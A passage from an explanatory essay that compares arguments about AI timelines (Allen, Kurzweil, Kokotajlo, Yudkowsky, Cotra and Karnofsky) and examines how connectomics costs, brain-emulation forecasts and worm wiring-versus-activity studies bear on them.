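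AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the essay into premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

- Scientists could work out in detail how the brain works. Allen thinks this would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which advances irregularly and shows no sign of speeding up exponentially.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain. A good scan would still leave them needing to know how each part behaves, and they know little about that.
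- AI researchers could create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that they were far from doing so in 2011 and were not improving fast.

The "complexity brake" is his reason for expecting slow progress in both brain science and AI. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each advance makes the next one harder. The economist Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes the passage that applies this to the brain. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution and environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually. If so, working out one circuit does little to explain the next. Kling suspects that the same brake has slowed cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world also looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified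 it.

AI Impacts thinks the essay gives too little evidence to settle the matter. Showing that progress is slow and has far to go is not enough to show that it will fall short by a particular year. Allen would also need some measure of how fast brain science and AI were advancing and how much was left.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complains that Allen seems not to have read the book whose title he was playing on. His main answer to the complexity brake is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he puts at about 50 million bytes after compression, about half of it for the brain. That is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. To model a pancreas, he argues, researchers would work out what one islet cell does and extend that to a large group of cells, without simulating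 every part of each. He also defends his smooth trends by arguing that individual research projects are unpredictable but their combined result can be regular, much as a gas obeys simple laws although nobody can predict the path of a molecule.

The genome argument is a good reply to the claim that evolution refined every circuit separately, but it is weaker as an argument about dates, because even a compact set of instructions can take a long time to decipher. Scientists have had both the wiring and the genome of the worm since the 1990s and still cannot emulate it. Kurzweil and Allen both expected much of AI's software to come from studying the brain, so they disagreed mainly about how fast that study would progress.

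### Copying brains and building AI

These arguments combine a weak claim, that copying brains is slow, with a strong one, that nobody can build advanced AI without understanding brains, or at least understanding thought. In *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of extracts, Allen and Greaves make the strong claim outright, writing that nobody can create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". The sixth step of the worm argument also depends on the strong claim.

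The worm is fair evidence for the weak claim. But a forecaster who accepts that claim need not change an AI date unless the forecast relies on copying brains or learning from them. Cotra's forecast relies instead on training to produce the software. The worm's modellers are stuck because they cannot measure the strengths of its synapses. AI developers don't need to measure connection strengths, because training sets them. In *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong discussion of Allen's essay, a reader similarly complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence.

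The strong claim would push AI dates back if it were true, but the record since 2011 counts against it. AI developers have made most of their progress by training larger networks on more data, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with getting this right. Building from scratch was the one route of Allen's three that advanced, and it did so without the deep understanding he thought it needed. His defenders can still argue that some remaining ability will require such understanding, but they need to name the ability and explain why more training will not supply it.

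### Birds and aircraft

To illustrate their point, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. That is true, but engineers built aircraft that do not work like birds.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo developed the comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who points out that birds flap while the proposed machines have fixed wings, that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. Every point was reasonable, but aircraft still arrived in 1903, and more than a century later researchers still had no complete theory of flapping flight.

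Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces intricate designs whether or not simple ones would work. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would leave children exposed to predators for longer. Evolution therefore favored efficient, complicated designs, even if a large and simple network could do the same job. The brain would look equally mysterious whether advanced AI was five years away or a hundred, so its mystery is almost no evidence either way.

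Kokotajlo does not think this refutes every argument from the brain. A good one has to show that AI needs some particular property, and that developers will not find it soon after their networks are large enough and trained enough. His example is learning from little data, which AI would need because managing a company or leading an army offers few chances to practise. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and larger networks might close only part of the gap. He calls this a good argument but is not convinced. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that flight would have to wait for engines as efficient as a bird's metabolism, or for a solution to steering. Aircraft did not need that efficiency, and steering was easier than it looked.

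The comparison also provides some support for brain-based dates. Kokotajlo guessed that the key quantity in flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, then hired an assistant to collect figures for historical engines. Powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who would invent the aeroplane, while progress in engines determined the decade. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* puts more weight on insight. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, built models of lift from what they saw, and tested them in wind tunnels and gliders. Both accounts can be true, since powered flight required both a good enough engine and a way to control the aircraft.

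Kokotajlo considers one case weak evidence and wants a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature. The difficulty is choosing the right quantity before the invention exists. *Biological Anchors* describes a hypothetical Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he expects people to do so once someone builds a ship as large as the moon. Ships were getting larger at the time, but space travel did not depend on their size.

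### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters who count the brain's operations are in the Victorian's position. His essay is an imagined dialogue with several of them, from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. He argues that the date of advanced AI depends on three things:

- how much computing is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
- how much people know about building AI, which nobody knows how to measure;
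- how much computing it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known.

Not knowing even one of these is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. Biology offers a single data point, the amount of computing that evolution's methods needed, and human engineers will use other methods. Yudkowsky cites Moravec as evidence. Moravec predicted the growth of supercomputers almost exactly, and they reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008, about when he expected, but advanced AI did not follow.

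Yudkowsky tests the reasoning by applying it to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AI will use about the same, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. People reject this inference because they know how differently neurons and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky argues that the computing comparison looks better only because people don't know how brains use computation or how the first advanced AI will.

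Yudkowsky's other main point is that new methods can arrive before the date forecast from a biological anchor. In about 2006, someone calculated that evolution had used 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AI was a long way off. Researchers then learned to train deep networks by gradient descent, which improves a network through many small corrections and needs far less computation than evolution's search. Yudkowsky says he could not have predicted gradient descent, but could have predicted that some advance would make the figure too high, because knowledge accumulates. He expects the same to happen to Cotra's estimate of some 10<sup>13</sup> rounds of training on a model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. He thinks that if AI arrives in 2040, it will come from methods that nobody in 2021 knew how to use.

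Cotra allows for better algorithms by assuming that the computation required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate of improvement captures the effect of new methods. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006 should have matched any result of 2021 when given 50 times the computing. But researchers in 2006 could not get much out of extra computing, because networks with more than a few layers did not train properly. A winning entry in a 2007 competition to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, since nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single large model.

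Yudkowsky does not derive a date of his own from these arguments. He notes that people were still calling flight fifty years away two years before it happened, and he expects little more warning for AI. In the dialogue, his opponents point out that he is inconsistent in calling Cotra's estimate too high while denying that it sets an upper limit. He concedes the point and separates the two claims. He thinks the method provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and he believes on other grounds that her dates are too late.

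### Replies from Open Philanthropy's side

Karnofsky's defence of the forecast as a bound is partly a reply to this objection. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that Cotra discussed other routes to AI in her report. She reasoned that these routes could only make her probabilities too low, but she still used those probabilities as a central estimate because other considerations suggested they were too high. She expected the model to be too optimistic about early dates such as 2025, because data and testing might lag behind computing, and too pessimistic about late dates such as 2075, because researchers might well have found an entirely different path by then.

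Karnofsky answers the point about the brain's 20 watts by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if power tracked AI's abilities as computing does. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and approach the brain's power consumption just as it began to succeed at vision and speech. He thinks computing roughly meets the equivalent conditions. This is a better answer than insisting that brains and computers are alike, because it rests on an observed relation between computing and performance. Its weakest part is the loose comparison with insects.

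The two men disagree most directly about whether the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, the cost of that route does not set an upper limit. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT was a strong contender. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4 while remaining large trained networks, so the evidence so far favors Karnofsky. But Yudkowsky was talking about the exact design and training methods of the time, and developers have since changed both.

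Karnofsky also thinks it unreasonable to be confident that a completely new approach will emerge by 2040. When he wrote, neural networks had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. If researchers changed approach more often before 2012, he suspects it was because they were making less progress.

Another dispute concerns Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put advanced AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule, with a median of about 2050. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts do not follow it closely, and that his own median was 40 years away while some readers of the report had medians of 15 years or less. A commenter who fitted a line to the historical forecasts agreed that the rule fit poorly, though it fit better once he dropped every forecast later than 2100. Karnofsky also does not find the comparison with Moravec embarrassing.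 He argues that if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as he takes Yudkowsky to expect, then Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

Another commenter thought Karnofsky had missed the main point, that evolution and human research search for intelligent designs in very different ways. In this view, a forecaster has to show that the computation one needed is evidence of how much the other will need. Karnofsky answered that, despite the difference, it is still reasonable to guess that people will need no more computation than evolution did. This kind of guess is easiest to accept for the evolution anchor, because the figure is so large. It is harder to accept for the anchors Cotra weights most heavily, since nobody has built a human-level mind by training a brain-sized network.

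### Where the objections conflict

Allen and Yudkowsky agree that computing power alone does not produce AI and that knowledge is what is missing. Allen treats the brain's intricacy as a sign of how much AI researchers have to learn, whereas Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation.

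A forecaster therefore cannot combine the two objections into a stronger case against a date like 2050. If Allen is right, the date is probably too early, because brain science has to come first. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers can build AI without that science, and 2050 is one guess among many. Averaging the two views might lead back to 2050, but neither Allen nor Yudkowsky accepts the reasoning behind that date.

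Allen and Yudkowsky would also react differently to a working emulation of the worm. It would remove one of Allen's reasons for expecting a long wait, while Yudkowsky could regard it as irrelevant unless it taught AI researchers something they could use. His argument leaves that possibility open, because if new methods can come from anywhere, some could come from brain maps.

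## The case that mapping brains could itself bring AI sooner

Brain maps could bring AI sooner in two ways. Neuroscientists might map and model a human brain well enough to run it on a computer, and that model would itself be an advanced AI. Or they might use smaller maps to discover how brains learn, and AI developers could build the same methods into their own systems. The second way could affect AI timelines much earlier, because it might need a map of only part of a mouse brain rather than an entire human brain.

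### Running a copy of a brain

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulation as a large engineering job that requires no theory of intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a model using what they know about each type of cell, and run the model on a fast enough computer. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer who writes an emulator for an obsolete computer must reproduce how its processor responds to each instruction, but doesn't need to understand the programs that run on it. Likewise, nobody would need to know how a brain produces speech or plans, as long as the model of each cell was good enough.

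This is a strong answer to Allen's complexity brake, because the scanning procedure is the same however much the circuits differ. Emulation would also set a latest date for human-level AI, regardless of progress in machine learning. A faithful copy of a skilled engineer could do whatever the engineer can do, and its owner could make thousands more copies.

Hanson expected brain emulations within about a century, and before any other kind of human-level AI. He based that order partly on asking AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability, which at a steady pace leaves centuries to go. AI has since advanced far faster than those answers implied, so this evidence no longer supports the view that emulations will come first.

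### Borrowing the brain's methods

AI developers could use discoveries about the brain long before anyone emulates a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of this. It argues that extracting some of the brain's abilities is much easier than reproducing all of them, so solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would mostly help to build more capable AI.

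Adam Marblestone, who heads a non-profit that sets up scientific research organisations, wrote a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that described what AI might borrow from the brain. They proposed that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by improving its score on some measure, but that the measures differ between brain areas and change as an animal grows up. AI developers have often trained on one simple measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word. If evolution found a better set of measures and built them into the brain's wiring, a detailed map could help researchers identify them.

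Brain mapping could speed up AI the most if Byrnes's argument about the lifetime anchor is right. If human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm, someone might find it using a brain map, and Byrnes estimates that industrial-scale systems could follow within ten years. If Kurzweil is also right that the brain repeats a limited number of patterns, a map of one piece of cortex might be enough to show the pattern for the rest.

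Payne (2024) says in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that a mouse map might help AI developers copy the brain's ability to learn continually and use little energy. A mouse map would be more useful for this than a fly map because a mouse's brain has structures much more like a person's. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops mapping technology, and so has an interest in mapping being seen as useful.

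Neuroscientists have at least shown that a map can help to explain learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a September 2026 study of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, where a circuit learns to predict sensory signals. The study was led from Columbia University with help from their own team. By combining the circuit's wiring with other information, the researchers built what Januszewski and Jain consider the most complete model yet of how any vertebrate brain learns. They needed the other information because wiring alone does not reveal how synapses change, which is what an AI developer would most like to know.

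Better brain maps might also make AI safer without bringing it any sooner. Byrnes has argued for connectomics on safety grounds, because maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could show how the brain produces social instincts. Developers who gave AI similar instincts might make it behave better.

### What a map costs

Both routes depend on the price of maps, which has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold drop. At $16,500 per neuron, the whole worm map would have cost about $5 million.

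Mouse neurons are larger and more branched than fly neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that correcting the tracing of one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons, a physician who led the project behind the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated what an entire mouse brain would cost. Schons summarises its figures:

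- Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years.
- Proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.
- The whole job would take up to 17 years.

For a mouse's 70 million neurons, the zebrafish price leads to nearly the same place:

70,000,000 neurons × $100 = $7 billion

The match with Wellcome's lower figure means that Wellcome had already assumed proofreading far cheaper than $1,000 a neuron, at which the bill would be $70 billion. Schons nevertheless thinks that recent advances have opened a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. That requires a price of:

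$100,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000 neurons = about $1.43 per neuron

| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about $16,500 |
| Larval zebrafish, recent projects | about $100 |
| Mouse, proofreading only, at recent rates | about $1,000 |
| Mouse, proofreading only, from Wellcome's total | $100 to $300 |
| Mouse, if the whole map is to cost $1 billion | about $14 |
| Mouse, if the whole map is to cost $100 million | about $1.43 |
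| Human, if the whole map is to cost $1 billion | about $0.01 |

Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. Google Research trained its tracing system, PATHFINDER, on thousands of corrected neurons to reject joins between fragments that would produce an implausible shape. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's range to roughly $90 million to $260 million.

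E11 Bio is trying to cut the same cost with molecular barcodes. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, combinations. In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each combination, though each extra tag doubles the number of combinations. Payne also expects light microscopes to do the imaging for a tenth of the price, and newer software to cut the cost of automatic tracing by a factor of 10 to 100.

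If all these savings worked together, the total would be between $120 million and $370 million. The estimate before savings includes the roughly $800 million that Wellcome allowed for aligning images and tracing cells. The $100 million target is therefore a little below the optimistic end. The target also assumes that savings from different methods can be combined, although Google's researchers developed PATHFINDER for electron microscopy and PRISM uses light. Storage could add another large cost. Payne notes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so computers would have to compress the data as it arrived. In the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the evidence better than the $100 million target.

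### Whole-mouse projects at the end of 2026

Nobody has mapped an entire mouse brain, and the largest funded projects aim to map only parts of one. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described their next mouse project as a map of "a portion" of the brain. They also wrote that checking a fly map takes years of human effort, so automatic proofreading had not yet removed that bottleneck even for flies.

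The main public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 and expects to run for ten years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Its centre at Harvard planned to image 10 cubic millimetres, including the hippocampal formation, a region essential to memory. The grant summary, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), puts the whole brain at 50 times that volume. Another centre, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, is developing a whole-mouse electron microscopy pipeline under a grant that runs until August 2028, according to NIH records.

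Funding has been less reliable than the technology. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that several mouse connectome teams lost federal grants in 2025 when the US government cut Harvard's funding. Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money for research of all kinds affected by the cuts. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* programme continues, and has reissued a call for technology projects with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

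E11 Bio gives the earliest date for a complete map. In December 2024 Payne predicted one within five years, and Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the organisation's price as $100 million. The plan is to image roughly ten times as much tissue each year as the year before. Five such increases would multiply the volume by 100,000, so if it only doubled in even one of those years, the project would be far short of a whole brain at the end of 2029.

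A mouse map in the early 2030s is possible, but nobody has yet fully funded one. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Schons extrapolates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and each one after that would cost tens of billions.

### When experts expect emulations

An emulation also needs data on how the mapped neurons behave. The best optical recordings follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many. Schons expects that recording every cell in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible even after proofreading is automated. Modellers would have to infer much of the activity from structure and molecules, a method he calls speculative.

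With that caveat, he expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and either could cost ten times as much. The human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

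In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated the same three to eight years for the small animals, and "a few decades" for a human brain. This is weak confirmation, because one of the institute's researchers helped write the survey that Schons led.

The best evidence of wider opinion is *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Some specialized in memory, and most had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median respondent expected a worm emulation around 2045, later than Schons expects a fly emulation.

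Different definitions explain some of the gap. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues required a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's, while Schons's definition is less demanding. Schons also relied on conversations with experts, many of them working on emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed a broader group, but only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied. The survey's dates are also coarse, because respondents chose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150.

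Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, plans to move much faster. After connecting a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body in March 2026, it said it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Hanson and Sandberg are among its advisers. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's founder, Andregg (2026), lists discovering evolution's "intelligence algorithms" as one of three reasons for the work, so the company hopes to follow both routes.

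| Forecaster | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems, 2026 | fly, announced in 2026 | 2028 | no date |
| Schons, 2026 | fly or zebrafish, 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, perhaps ten years later | late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| The same survey, 10% to 90% confidence | worm, 2035 to 2055 | 2045 to 2095 | 2075 to 2200 |

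Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* calls Eon's date ambitious "to put it mildly". The NIH programme aims to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless another group scans much faster, Eon would have to guess most of the wiring, so its model would not meet the minimum standard for emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues propose.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

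Neuroscientists have set dates like Eon's before. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005, told an audience in 2009 that his field could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a block of rat cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre. Nobody had mapped that tissue synapse by synapse, so the team generated the wiring from rules based on samples. The project closed at the end of 2024 without coming close to simulating a human brain.

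Markram also led the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Union programme that started in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott because they objected to how the project was run and thought its approach too narrow. After a mediator's report, the project changed its leadership and put more effort into shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million, without producing the simulated human brain it had become famous for promising.

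These projects are good evidence against dates announced by people raising money for a simulation. They are weaker evidence about emulation itself, because they began before anyone had a complete map of even a fly's brain, and a modern project could start from measured wiring. But Markram's team had plenty of computing power and money by the field's standards and still lacked the data to set its models' parameters. Schons considers this lack of data the main obstacle today.

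### Could a human emulation come before advanced AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, compares these dates with forecasts for AI. Its author expects AI that matches people at most mental work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away. The author concludes that the two ranges hardly overlap and that AI will come first.

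There are two parts to the work, according to the memo. One is scanning a particular brain. The other, which the author calls functionalization, is learning the rules by which neurons respond and change. Scanning is expensive but mostly a matter of scale. With faster optics than today's best expansion microscopes use, a one-year scan of a human brain would take about 16,000 microscopes and cost some $4 billion. The rules are harder, and they get harder as the timescale grows:

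- Over milliseconds, a neuron responds to its inputs in ways that biophysicists understand well.
- Over minutes and hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker.
- Over days and weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones.

Most current models cover only the first of these. They leave out lasting plasticity, so their synapse strengths stay fixed. The author thinks such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a lasting memory or learn a skill. Andregg acknowledges the same limit in Eon's fly. Language models also run with fixed weights, but they can reread everything in their input. A brain keeps much of what it learned an hour ago in altered synapses, so a copy of an engineer's brain with fixed synapses would be a poor substitute for the engineer.

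Adding plasticity to an emulation would require measuring how synapses change, which today's methods cannot do. Researchers would have to image the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but current mapping destroys the brain. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them afterwards. The author estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not know how many would be needed. Sleep loss, antidepressants and sedatives alter how people learn or feel while leaving their wiring largely intact, so an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might resemble someone permanently drugged.

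AI would speed up some of this work. In the memo's scenario, even a superintelligent AI needs three to twelve months to work out the rules, two to four months to test them on a mouse, and another two to four to scan a person. Neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, regardless of the experimenter's intelligence. Schons makes a similar point about chemistry and physical handling. If the memo and Schons are right, advanced AI is more likely to lead to human emulation than human emulation is to lead to advanced AI.

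This conclusion depends on AI arriving soon. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052, so an emulation in the late 2040s could have arrived first. That possibility would still have added little to the forecast, because the median neuroscientist in the survey gives only a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Emulation matters mainly to forecasters who think AI might stall for half a century, because it is another way human-level AI could arrive before 2150.

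### How much could maps speed up AI research?

AI researchers could borrow ideas from the brain before anyone emulates a human one, so the comparison of dates does not rule out this route. The memo tries to estimate how much such borrowing could matter by looking at the past. An appendix, written mostly by Anthropic's AI model Claude, sorts 20 major AI innovations by how much they drew on neuroscience. It lists two that drew on it strongly, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that recognise images, and five that drew on it weakly, including attention. It lists the other 13 as not drawing on it at all, including backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, and the transformer, the design behind large language models.

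Some of the best-known links ran from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions of reward step by step, came from computer science and behavioural psychology in 1988. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons appear to signal the same kind of prediction error.

From this record and from the small size of neuroscience budgets, the author estimates that neuroscience will contribute about 3% of future AI progress, with zero as the single most likely figure. The next step is to ask what an extra $100 million for emulation research would do. Relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so the extra money equals about 7% of one year's work:

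3% × 7% × 365 days = about 0.8 days

The length of the AI timeline doesn't affect the estimate. If AI is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but the $100 million is a smaller share of everything spent in the meantime. The gain ranges from about five hours with the lowest inputs to about four days with the highest.

The calculation is useful for a donor deciding whether a grant would hasten AI, but less useful for judging whether mapping as a whole could change a forecast. At 3%, all of neuroscience would shorten a ten-year wait by about four months. Counting innovations also treats the idea of a neural network as one item among 20, although every later item on the list uses or improves neural networks. And an average over past work is a poor guide to a one-time discovery.

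The author allows for that possibility in a second estimate, which uses a 20% chance each decade that neuroscientists find something fundamental that AI researchers have missed. If each such discovery saves five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, which the author considers generous. Someone who shares Byrnes's suspicion that the brain uses a better learning algorithm could reasonably choose a higher estimate. But the maps most likely to reveal that algorithm, of whole mouse brains with their molecules labelled, will probably not exist before the 2030s. A forecaster who expects advanced AI by then has little reason to change the date because of them.

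### Three questions that divide the forecasters

There are three main disagreements among Yudkowsky, people who predict AI's arrival from computing power, people who point out that the worm's nervous system has been mapped but is still not understood, and people who expect brain maps to help.

1. *Does wiring give function?* Emulation is much closer if a connectome and a few general rules are enough to predict what neurons do. The argument from the worm assumes they are not. Neuroscientists lean towards wiring as the place where memories are kept: 70.5% of those whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed agreed that lasting memories lie mainly in connections and their strengths. Yet the median respondent gave only a 40% chance that a preserved brain, without recordings from the living animal, could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced its memories. With recordings, the figure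 rose to 62%.
2. *How much computing does it take?* Cotra's dates depend on the answer for matching the brain's performance. An emulation could take thousands of times more. Yudkowsky thinks neither number reveals when AI will arrive.
3. *Does AI need anything from brains?* Allen thought it needed a deep understanding of them. Byrnes takes seriously the idea that it needs one algorithm, and Cotra's forecast assumes that ordinary training can do without either. If she is right, even a perfect emulation of a mouse would leave AI dates where they were.

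## Whether wiring predicts activity in the worm

A wiring diagram can be correct in every detail and still not determine what the network does. For example, a neuron might excite itself through ten contacts, each of which feeds back 0.08 of the neuron's activity at every time step. The total fed back, called the loop gain, is 0.8, so an activity of 1 falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, and to about 0.11 after ten steps. If each contact feeds back 0.12 instead, the loop gain is 1.2 and the same starting activity grows to about 6.2 in ten steps, even though an electron microscope would show ten contacts in both cases.

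A short recording would show how much the contacts contribute. If activity fell from 1 to 0.8 in one step, they would contribute 0.08 each on average. But a whole nervous system has thousands of unknown strengths, and many of its connections could be either excitatory or inhibitory, so modellers need to know how much recording is enough.

### How many neurons to record

Recordings are also ambiguous, because different connection strengths can produce the same activity. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach, and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues cite this result in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) to explain why nobody can work out the properties of a worm's neurons from its behaviour, or even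 from its ongoing neural activity. A model with the wrong strengths can match every recording and still fail in a situation the recordings did not cover.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of artificial networks to test how much a connectome narrows the possibilities for neural activity. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for all the others. Two of the teachers had real wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the system that tracks an adult fly's heading.

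Beiran's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* shows that the map alone often did not determine the network's behaviour. When the student also had recordings from a small number of neurons, it predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. Students without the connectome could not. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the size of the network. If 10,000 neurons all follow mixtures of five patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can reveal much about the rest.

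This is encouraging for modelling large brains, since nobody can record all of one. But the teachers were easier to copy than real brains. Each followed the same kind of equations as its student, and every signal travelled along a connection that the student also had. A mouse's brain in everyday life probably also has many more patterns of activity than the circuit behind a fly's sense of direction. The worm offers a harder test, because researchers have both its wiring and recordings from most of the neurons in its head.

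### Synapse counts and correlated activity

For a long time researchers could record many worm neurons at once but couldn't tell which neuron was which, so they could not match the recordings to the map. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a strain of worm whose neurons carry different combinations of coloured markers. The team recorded 21 heads and 21 tails while exposing the worms to salt and two odours. They compared the number of synapses between each pair of neurons with how closely the pair's activity rose and fell together.

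The number of synapses between two neurons had almost no relationship to how correlated their activity was. In the head, the number of chemical synapses accounted for 0.5% of the variation in correlation, and the number of electrical synapses for 2.8%. In the tail, the figures were 1.5% and 1.7%. Rescaling the synapse counts did not strengthen the relationship, and neither did analyzing the periods with and without a stimulus separately.

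The finding split neuroscientists, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Some could not believe it, while others thought it no stranger than the difference between hardware and software. An independent team replicated it the following year. But the finding came from a crude test of whether wiring matters. Two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both, and a synapse count leaves out indirect routes between cells. A better test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond, which researchers increasingly call measuring "causal connectivity" (Simons Foundation, 2022).

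### Stimulating one neuron at a time

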